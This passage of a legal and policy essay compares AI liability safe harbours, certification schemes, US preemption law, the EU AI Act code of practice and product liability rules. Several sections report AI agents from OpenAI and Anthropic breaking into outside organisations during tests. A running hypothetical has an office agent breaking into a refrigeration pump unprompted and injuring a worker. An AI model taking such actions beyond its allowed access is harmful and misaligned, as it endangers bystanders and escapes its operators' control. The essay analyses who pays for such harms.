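The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It therefore protected negligent developers only from claims over the largest harms. One injured warehouse worker would have kept her claim, but if the ammonia had seriously injured 150 people and the accident met the rest of the definition, none of them could have recovered damages from a developer that was only negligent.

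OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB 3444, arguing that it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor who studies AI liability, told Fortune (2026) that the bill offered "near total protection from liability" in return for "a very weak requirement". Weil seems right about the exchange, since the bill set no minimum standard for the protocol a developer had to publish. SB 3444 went to a Senate committee on 18 February 2026. PPC Land reported that the committee had a deadline of 24 April, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists no vote.

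California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury and property damage. The certificates would have come from private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" approved by the attorney general. The bill stalled in the state Senate that year.

### Ball's proposal for licensed private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a detailed plan of the same kind. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promoted SB 813, and later advised the Trump White House on AI.

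1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private certifiers that have the technical skill and are independent of the industry. There should be several, so that they compete.
2. Each certifier publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer may choose a certifier or stay out of the system altogether. If it joins and meets the standards, it receives a certificate, and the certifier audits it once a year.
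4. The certificate protects the developer from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier can also withdraw it when a developer stops complying.
6. The commission periodically audits the certifiers. If it revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer with a certificate from that body loses its protection.

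Collective loss of protection is supposed to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient certifier. A developer that picks a lax certifier risks losing its own protection because of another company's accident.

The safe harbour is narrower than the one in SB 3444 in some respects. It does not cover consumer protection or other statutory claims, so California could still sue OpenAI for deception. It also does not cover claims over a developer's own use of its models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests, so a certificate would not have protected it from tort claims over that attack.

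The ammonia case is less clear, because the agent broke in on its own while doing an ordinary task. Ball's plan protects the developer only if the break-in counts as misuse by the customer. The developer might argue that the customer misused the agent by giving it too much access, but the worker could convincingly reply that the customer never asked for a break-in. If the customer had ordered the break-in, the worker would probably lose her negligence claim against the developer.

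Ball also suggests weaker versions. One would give certified developers full protection only for incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, they would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Another version would give them only the presumption, but against every kind of tort claim. The threshold version is more sensible than SB 3444 because protection shrinks as the damage grows.

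### Is the exchange worth making?

A developer cannot know today what a jury will consider reasonable several years from now. Which AI cases reach a verdict first will depend on which accidents happen, who sues and where, and Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set American companies back in their competition with China. A certifier could tell a developer in advance what it had to do. It could also hire specialists and revise its tests between model releases. By contrast, the Reavis family's case took almost five years from the accident to the appeals court's decision.

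Ball compares AI with electricity and telephones. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines, and Ball thinks intelligence has even more possible uses and misuses. If developers of general-purpose models have to answer for every foreseeable misuse, the list may be endless. This is a serious objection to broad liability for misuse. But a telephone company does not plan the fraud or write the script, and an AI agent may do both. Ball also includes monitoring how people use models among the safeguards for which only developers can take primary responsibility. A developer that can spot and stop an attack has more control over it than an electricity supplier does.

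The plan's treatment of victims is its hardest part to defend. Ball complains that only about half of the money from American tort litigation reaches injured people, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But that programme pays people from a fund financed by a tax on vaccines, and his plan has no fund. Someone injured by a user of a certified model could sue the user, who may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. A victim who couldn't recover money from the user would be considerably better off under the tort system, even if only half of the money reached injured people.

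Certification also has to replace the incentive that it removes. Take the earlier example of a safeguard that costs $2 million and reduces other people's expected loss by $4 million. A developer that expects to pay for its negligence has a reason to add it. Inside the safe harbour, the main reason is the fear of losing the certificate. Let *V* be the certificate's value to the developer and *d* the amount by which omitting the safeguard raises the chance of losing it. The developer then gains from the safeguard only if

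*d* × *V* > $2 million.

If the certificate is worth $100 million, *d* has to exceed two percentage points. A strict certifier could easily achieve that, but one anxious to keep its clients might not. Revoking a certifier's licence is also a clumsy remedy. If the certifier covered most of the leading developers, revocation would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits, so the commission might well decide against it.

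Competition between certifiers should help keep standards current, as should a deadline for updates like Ohio's. Immunity works in the other direction, because lawsuits are one of the ways people discover that a standard is out of date. The Reavis family was able to challenge a seat standard from the 1960s only because Texas had given Toyota a presumption and not an immunity. (Most claims settle or fail before trial, as Ball points out, so one shouldn't exaggerate how much the public learns from them.)

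Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, a seller of anti-terrorism technology approved by the Department of Homeland Security must carry liability insurance, and its liability for a terrorist attack cannot exceed the required cover. The seller knows its maximum liability, and victims can still claim compensation. An AI safe harbour with compulsory insurance would address much of the concern about compensating victims, although Anthropic has warned investors that the harm from a catastrophe might exceed what all insurers together could pay.

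### When federal law overrides a state claim

Congress can go further than any state because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over conflicting state law, including the law of negligence. Congress may override state law expressly, which is known as express preemption. Courts may also infer preemption if nobody could obey both laws at once, or if the state law would obstruct Congress's aims. In the Supreme Court's decisions on ordinary products, whether state law was preempted has depended heavily on what the federal government actually decided.

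A federal statute forbids states to impose any "requirement" on medical devices that differs from the federal ones or adds to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the duty of care in negligence counts as a requirement. It therefore rejected the claims of Charles Riegel, who was having heart surgery in 1996 when a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The catheter had passed the FDA's most demanding review, which takes the agency about 1,200 hours per device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that went through a much quicker review, which averaged 20 hours and mainly checked whether the device resembled one already on sale.

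*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) shows that a claim can fail even when Congress appears to have preserved it. Alexis Geier was injured in a 1987 Honda without an airbag. Under the federal car safety statute, meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability at common law (the law that judges develop case by case). But regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags, automatic belts and other devices, and phase them in gradually. The court held, by five votes to four, that a state duty to install airbags would defeat that plan, so Geier's claim failed.

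In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), FDA approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from a state negligence claim. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with the company's anti-nausea drug. Federal rules allowed the company to strengthen the label's warning without waiting for permission, so it could have obeyed both federal law and Vermont's negligence law. Levine kept her award of more than $6 million.

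The closest precedent for voluntary AI standards is *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a motorboat in 1995 and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's maker for not fitting a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had studied guards and decided in 1990 not to require them. The US Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed, because declining to impose a federal rule does not forbid states from having one. An agency may decide against a rule because it lacks evidence, money or a design that suits every boat, and none of those reasons implies that manufacturers should be free of liability.

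### The accord and the executive orders

The case for preemption is weaker for the Joint Commitment than it was for the Coast Guard's decision. Congress had given the Coast Guard power to require propeller guards, whereas the Joint Commitment is a set of promises by companies, and the president's signature does not turn them into federal law. Following it would therefore give a developer no ground to ask a judge to dismiss a negligence claim.

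In December 2025, President Trump also tried to restrain state AI laws directly, through an executive order. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband funds from the states that have them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force must persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Congress has passed no general AI safety statute that a state law could conflict with.

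Shortly before 4 June 2026, according to Mollenkamp, Trump signed another order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Passing a review would be useful evidence of care, but *Riegel* would not protect the developer, because the statute in that case required approval before sale and expressly overrode additional state requirements. *Geier* would be the more promising precedent for developers, but only if Congress first gave an agency power over AI safeguards. If that agency then made a binding rule that let companies choose among several safeguards, in order to learn which worked best, a state claim that a company should have used a particular one might fail.

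### The federal bills of 2026

Congress could settle the question by statute. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The following month they introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July, with no later action. If Congress doesn't pass it before the present session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

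The FRONTIER Act would replace state duties with federal ones that are stricter in several ways. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an annual audit. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act does. The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days in most cases.

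In return, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws targeted. The bill would preserve "generally applicable" state laws that do not single out AI developers, but the text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) does not mention common-law claims in its section on state law.

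That omission lets developers argue that the bill overrides state injury claims. The bill displaces any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" in the three areas, and the Court in *Riegel* treated a negligence duty as a requirement. The injured warehouse worker's claim should still survive, because negligence applies to everyone and her complaint, that the agent could reach a refrigeration pump, has little to do with disclosure, audits or incident reports. A claim that a developer failed to tell the public about a catastrophic risk would be more likely to be overridden. One sentence preserving state injury claims would remove most of the doubt, though *Geier* shows that such a sentence does not always work.

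The FRONTIER Act would give immunity to verifiers, but not to developers. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the Act and the Commerce Department's rules could not be found to have committed it. Few organisations would audit frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. However, the main sanction for a careless audit would be the loss of a licence, and the Commerce Department would be responsible for noticing the carelessness.

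### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluations, but under Anthropic's bill the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to either the department or the evaluators. Hashim credited the draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

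Anthropic's draft would override much the same state safety laws as the FRONTIER Act would. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which would probably have blocked the four nonprofits' suit in California. Claims for compensation are different, because the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability", according to Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

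The draft seems partly inconsistent with Anthropic's own earlier position. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) urged Congress not to override state law without a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the best measures in the framework. It also opposed overriding common-law claims, and wrote that compliance with federal rules should not bring immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability. The draft's provisions on compensation appear to respect those limits, but its regulatory provisions offered evaluators without licences in exchange for overriding the state statutes, which is hard to call a rigorous regime.

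Safety advocates attacked the draft at once, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company had promised to change it. Cimino conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and said that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. He also called the draft a basis for discussion that left out some of what Anthropic wants in law.

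### If only voluntary rules remained

Suppose Congress overrode state duties and put nothing binding in their place. The result would depend on how much state law it removed.

If a federal override removed only statutes such as SB 53, developers could withdraw their safety frameworks, or weaken them without giving a reason, and states would stop receiving incident reports. The worker could still sue for negligence and show the jury any voluntary standards the developer had signed. The Federal Trade Commission could still act against deceptive promises. The worker would lose little because SB 53 covers only catastrophes, but the public would lose a law meant to reveal dangers before anyone is hurt.

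Removing injury claims as well would leave people like her with very little. Something similar happened in the United States to Juan Davila, whose health insurer, Aetna, would not immediately pay for the painkiller his doctor had prescribed. He took a cheaper one and suffered severe internal bleeding. He sued under a Texas statute that required health insurers to use ordinary care, but in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004) the Supreme Court held that federal employee-benefits law overrode his claim. The federal law would have let Davila demand the drug or its price, but it offered no compensation for his injury. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed that the federal law required this result and urged Congress to change that law.

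An AI law that broad would at least have to leave the worker a claim against the customer or the warehouse's owner, or she might recover nothing. Under such a law, the developer would have no legal reason to install the block its engineers had proposed.

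## Codes of practice and technical standards under European Union law

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. A voluntary code of practice, introduced after the Act, describes one way to meet those duties and show compliance. Following the code makes a company's dealings with its regulator easier, but it helps much less in a lawsuit by an injured person, because compensation in Europe depends on other laws.

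### The duties and the ways to meet them

Article 53 of the Act covers every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, which the Act calls a "provider". The provider has to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. (Many open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.)

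Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and keep the model and its hardware adequately secure. Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much security is adequate.

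Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in that detail, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office. A provider has three ways to show that it meets its duties.

| Route | Who writes the rules | Legal effect | Available for general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | The provider may rely on the code to show compliance | Yes, since August 2025 |
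| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | A European standards organisation, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity, on the matters the standard covers | Not yet |
| Other adequate means | The provider | None until the provider satisfies the Commission | Yes |

The code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. A provider may cite its adherence to the code as proof that it complies with the Act, but adherence creates no presumption of compliance under the Act and, under the code's own terms, "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The code's effect is therefore somewhere between evidence and a rebuttable presumption.

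The code is also meant to be temporary. Providers may rely on it only "initially", according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), because the Act expects harmonised standards to replace it. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules under *Article 56*. The Act as passed in 2024 also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", a power described in *Recital 117* (Mishcon de Reya). It is unclear what general validity would mean for a company that had refused to sign. The Commission has instead relied on a finding, made together with a board of member states' representatives, that the code is adequate.

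### What a signature is worth

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53. The chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

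That chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory must write a safety framework and examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. It must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and hold back any model whose risk exceeds that level. The company largely chooses the level itself, a weakness the code shares with SB 53. The code is more specific about reporting incidents. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, for example, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days for a critical incident.

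Lawyers have begun to read the code much as they would a statute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company answers for systemic risk by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. The commitment requires a company to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking independently that the system works. These resemble the four layers of the White House accord, but a signatory that neglects them has to explain itself to a regulator that can fine it.

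A signatory mainly gains predictability, because the supervisor will check its conduct against a detailed document instead of the broad wording of Article 55. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises less paperwork and "more legal certainty and trust" than other methods would bring. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine. This helps explain why companies that signed expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Signatories could also expect some patience at the start, since the Commission acknowledged in its *General FAQ* that they might need time to put all the measures in place.

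Signing the code of practice does not exempt a company from Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act or prevent the Commission from investigating it. It also has no effect on data protection law, copyright law or anyone's right to compensation.

### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It had listed 28 in April. Since then one company had joined and eight, none of them leading developers, had dropped off the list.

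TechInformed reported in 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, calling the rest "overreach", and that Meta had refused the whole code as too restrictive. No Chinese company had signed by then, and none was listed as a signatory a year later. Meta's refusal looks a little awkward now that Mark Zuckerberg has signed the White House accord, which also calls for outside assessment of models. He may have accepted the accord because it has no penalties. Meta also objected that the European code went further than the AI Act, which is a fair complaint if a regulator treats a voluntary code as the minimum.

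A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act. Meta has to prove by other means that it meets Articles 53 and 55, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected providers to have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters "another way". If the office keeps to that approach, a company that refused the code will still have to explain how its own methods compare with it. The code would then come closer to defining the legal duty than its voluntary status suggests.

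### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. It can also fine a company for giving it a misleading answer.

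Before ordering a company to act, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with it. The company can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding. Binding commitments are a more direct way to enforce a safety promise than California's suit against OpenAI, in which the state must prove that the company deceived the public.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models in use. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

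OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole code. After their models broke into outside organisations during tests, both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

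The companies have a serious argument that the Act does not cover the break-ins, because they happened during tests and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The Commission can answer that Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, so a company that assesses those risks badly has broken the law even if the tests are exempt. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", although the Act's definition of that phrase seems to cover planned trials and not an agent that escapes from one. The Commission's argument is more convincing for a model that was already on sale, or that went on sale later without a proper assessment, than for one that was never released.

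OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI might argue that the Commission's new powers don't cover that attack. The Commission could probably avoid much of this dispute by focusing on what the companies did after those powers took effect on 2 August.

The code's bigger practical weakness is that the AI Office depends on companies to tell it what their models can do. In an open letter described by Uuk, several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The EU has made some progress towards this. By 10 September, according to Cornelißen, its cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5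 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

### How a private standard becomes part of EU law

Harmonised standards would give companies more certainty than the code. Most come from CEN and CENELEC, private associations whose members are national standards bodies. In 2023 the Commission asked them to write standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The request did not cover general-purpose models, and no harmonised standard exists for those models yet.

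Even the standards for high-risk systems are late. The committees missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that October. The delay was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments dated 8 July, moved those rules to 2027 and 2028 but did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. A legislature that relies on private committees for the detail of its law may therefore have to delay parts of that law until the committees finish.

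A harmonised standard starts as a private document and gains legal effect in steps. The Commission requests it, a committee drafts it, and the Commission checks it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that meet the standard are then presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Other companies can comply in a different way, but proving that their own method is good enough may be slower and more expensive.

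The EU's Court of Justice considered the status of such standards in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the floors and walls. Repairs cost James Elliott about €1.5 million, and it sued under Irish contract law, which required the stone to be of merchantable quality and fit for its purpose. A European harmonised standard covered that kind of stone, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how the standard affected the claim.

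The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference appears in the Official Journal, even though a private body wrote it, and that the court could therefore interpret it. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was fit for its purpose under the law of sale. The presumption existed to help building products move freely between member states, and the builder's contractual rights were a separate matter. The second holding matters more for AI developers, because if the presumption from a harmonised standard does not bind a court in a private dispute like that one, a voluntary code with no presumption is unlikely to.

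*Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024) concerned access to these standards. Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that publishes legal materials, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four standards, three on the safety of toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused because the standards bodies held copyright in them and earned money from selling copies. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that people therefore have an overriding interest in being able to read them. It did not decide whether copyright could protect the standards.

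Critics draw a broader objection from these cases. If a standard is part of the law, a private committee has helped write the law, and companies often have more money and staff for committee meetings than consumer groups or trade unions do. The danger is greater for AI than for crushed stone because a committee that decides, for example, how often a hiring system may wrongly reject women is making a political choice, and voters cannot remove its members.

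Defenders of harmonised standards usually argue that the Commission keeps control, because it writes the request for each standard and can refuse to publish the reference in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can also object. These checks work better when officials understand the subject well enough to find fault with a committee's draft. Objections to private authorship and paid access apply less to the code of practice, because independent experts wrote it and anyone can read it for free. However, the Commission chose those experts, and no parliament voted on the code.

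### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

Fines under the AI Act go to public funds, and the Act gives injured people no claim for damages. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence-type claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Such claims therefore remain a matter for each country's own law. The main European rules on compensation are now in Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, which covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write the directive into national law. (England still applies an Act of 1987 based on the previous directive.)

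The new directive treats software as a product, which settles a question still open in the United States. This includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's computer or the developer's. An older version of a model may still fall under the previous directive, but developers release new versions every few months, so the new rules should soon cover most of the systems that people use. The directive exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

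A claimant under the directive has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including how people could foreseeably use the product, whether the product can learn after release, any intervention by a regulator and the relevant safety requirements.

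Meeting official safety requirements therefore counts in the manufacturer's favour, but the court may still find the product defective. If the manufacturer breaks a mandatory requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered, the court must presume a defect, and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption. American negligence law likewise gives more weight to breaking a rule than to following one.

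Claimants also get help with evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both where the claimant shows that they are likely. These rules are important in countries where claimants cannot normally demand an opponent's internal files.

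The manufacturer has a defence if the defect resulted from the product's compliance with legal requirements, but only if the law required it to make the product in the dangerous way. A manufacturer that met a legal minimum and could have done more is not covered. The code of practice and harmonised standards are voluntary, so following either should not normally be enough to establish the defence.

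Member states cannot add a wider defence, because the directive generally forbids them to give claimants more or less protection than it provides. A national parliament could not copy the American proposals for safe harbours for these claims; the EU would have to amend the directive.

### A signatory in court

Suppose the ammonia leak happened in Rotterdam in 2027. The developer has signed the whole code, follows it carefully and has had no complaint from the AI Office. Its agent came onto the market in January of that year. The injured warehouse worker sues the developer under the Dutch law that implements the directive.

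The agent is a product and the developer is its manufacturer. The directive protects anyone injured by a defective product, so it covers the worker even though she never bought or used the agent. The developer's terms of service cannot limit her claim.

She would argue that people are entitled to expect an office agent not to break into industrial machinery. The developer would reply that it had followed a code that independent experts wrote and the Commission found adequate. A judge should give that some weight, particularly if the code dealt with the precaution in dispute. It probably didn't here, because the code requires a company to assess the risks of cyberattacks and of losing control over a model, but has no rule about whether an office agent may connect to a refrigeration pump.

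The worker could ask the court to order disclosure of the engineers' proposal for a $200,000 block. The proposal would show that a safer version of the agent was feasible and that the developer knew about the danger, though she would not need to prove either. If the developer disobeyed the order, the judge would have to presume that the agent was defective.

If she could show that the developer had broken Article 55 by assessing the risk of break-ins badly, she would ask the court to presume a defect on that ground too. The developer would object that Article 55 is about systemic risks to the whole EU, not one person's injury in a warehouse, and that it may not be a "product safety requirement". No court has decided these questions. A breach of the code alone would not create the presumption, because the code is voluntary, but it would be useful evidence that the developer had broken Article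 55.

The defence based on legal requirements would fail, because no law stopped the developer from adding the block. It might succeed if a food safety law had required agents to keep a connection to refrigeration controls open and that connection had caused the leak. In most member states, a developer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, but this developer's own engineers had discovered it. The developer could not reduce what it owed the worker by blaming the warehouse's poor security, although it might later recover some of the money from the warehouse's owner.

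She would therefore have a good chance of winning, and having signed the code would do little to protect the developer. The warehouse's owner would be worse placed, because the directive does not cover damage to property used only for business. To recover the cost of the pump, the owner would have to rely on a contract or bring a claim under ordinary Dutch law. The code would matter more in a claim based on fault.

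## Giving a private body power to make binding rules

The European code of practice matters because the AI Act gives it a role in regulation. The US has no comparable federal statute, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body that would write common safety standards. Such a body can bind its members by contract, but it can bind other companies only if a legislature delegates government power to it. The US Constitution limits how much of that power a private group may hold.

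### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, he proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates stockbrokers. The industry would provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive computers and specialists.

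The body would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models count as "frontier". Developers of those models would voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis wanted a board with a majority of independent members and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

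Hassabis had in mind a body under federal oversight, and for a while the Trump administration seemed interested. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cited a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan to put the body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which already oversees FINRA. But Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against a standards body. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also objected. A draft executive order stalled. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

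The companies went ahead on their own, hoping to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it is expected to set standards for pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Nobody has explained what it could do to a company that broke its standards.

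Much else was undecided in September, including who could join. Some of the planners wanted the body to test models itself because they doubted that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the resources to do all the testing. Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be part of the first round of evaluations, but they could be included later under the body's own benchmarks. The planners had discussed well-known candidates for its leadership, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them.

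There was no public sign by early December that the body had opened. The White House accord may have given it a useful role, since the six signatories must hire outside auditors and the accord sets no qualifications for them. Google, at least, still seems to want the government involved. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's policy paper proposes an industry-funded Federal AI Regulation Organization under government supervision. Developers would certify their own models to this organization before releasing a significantly more capable one.

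### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation that oversees roughly 3,200 firms, whose fees pay for most of its work. Its authority comes from the federal Securities Exchange Act, which Congress amended in 1938 to let brokers' associations register with the SEC and regulate their members. For decades a broker could decline to join FINRA's predecessor, and from the 1960s the SEC directly regulated brokers that didn't join. Congress ended that arrangement in 1983, and almost every broker that deals with the public must now belong to FINRA.

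To change a rule, FINRA normally files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it, invites comments and decides whether it is consistent with the Act. Some changes, such as new fees, can take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them on its own initiative.

Discipline begins with a complaint from FINRA's enforcement staff. A panel hears the case, and the losing side can appeal to a committee inside FINRA. The broker can then appeal to the SEC, which examines the case afresh and may cancel or reduce the penalty, and finally to a federal appeals court. FINRA can fine a member, suspend it or expel it. Because the statute requires membership, an expelled firm can no longer lawfully trade for the public.

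| | FINRA | The planned AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost every broker that deals with the public | Voluntary |
| New rules | The SEC approves most of them and can change any of them | No public agency has a say |
| Discipline | Internal hearing and appeal, then the SEC and a federal court | Not yet explained |
| Effect of expulsion | The firm must stop trading for the public | The company can keep releasing models |

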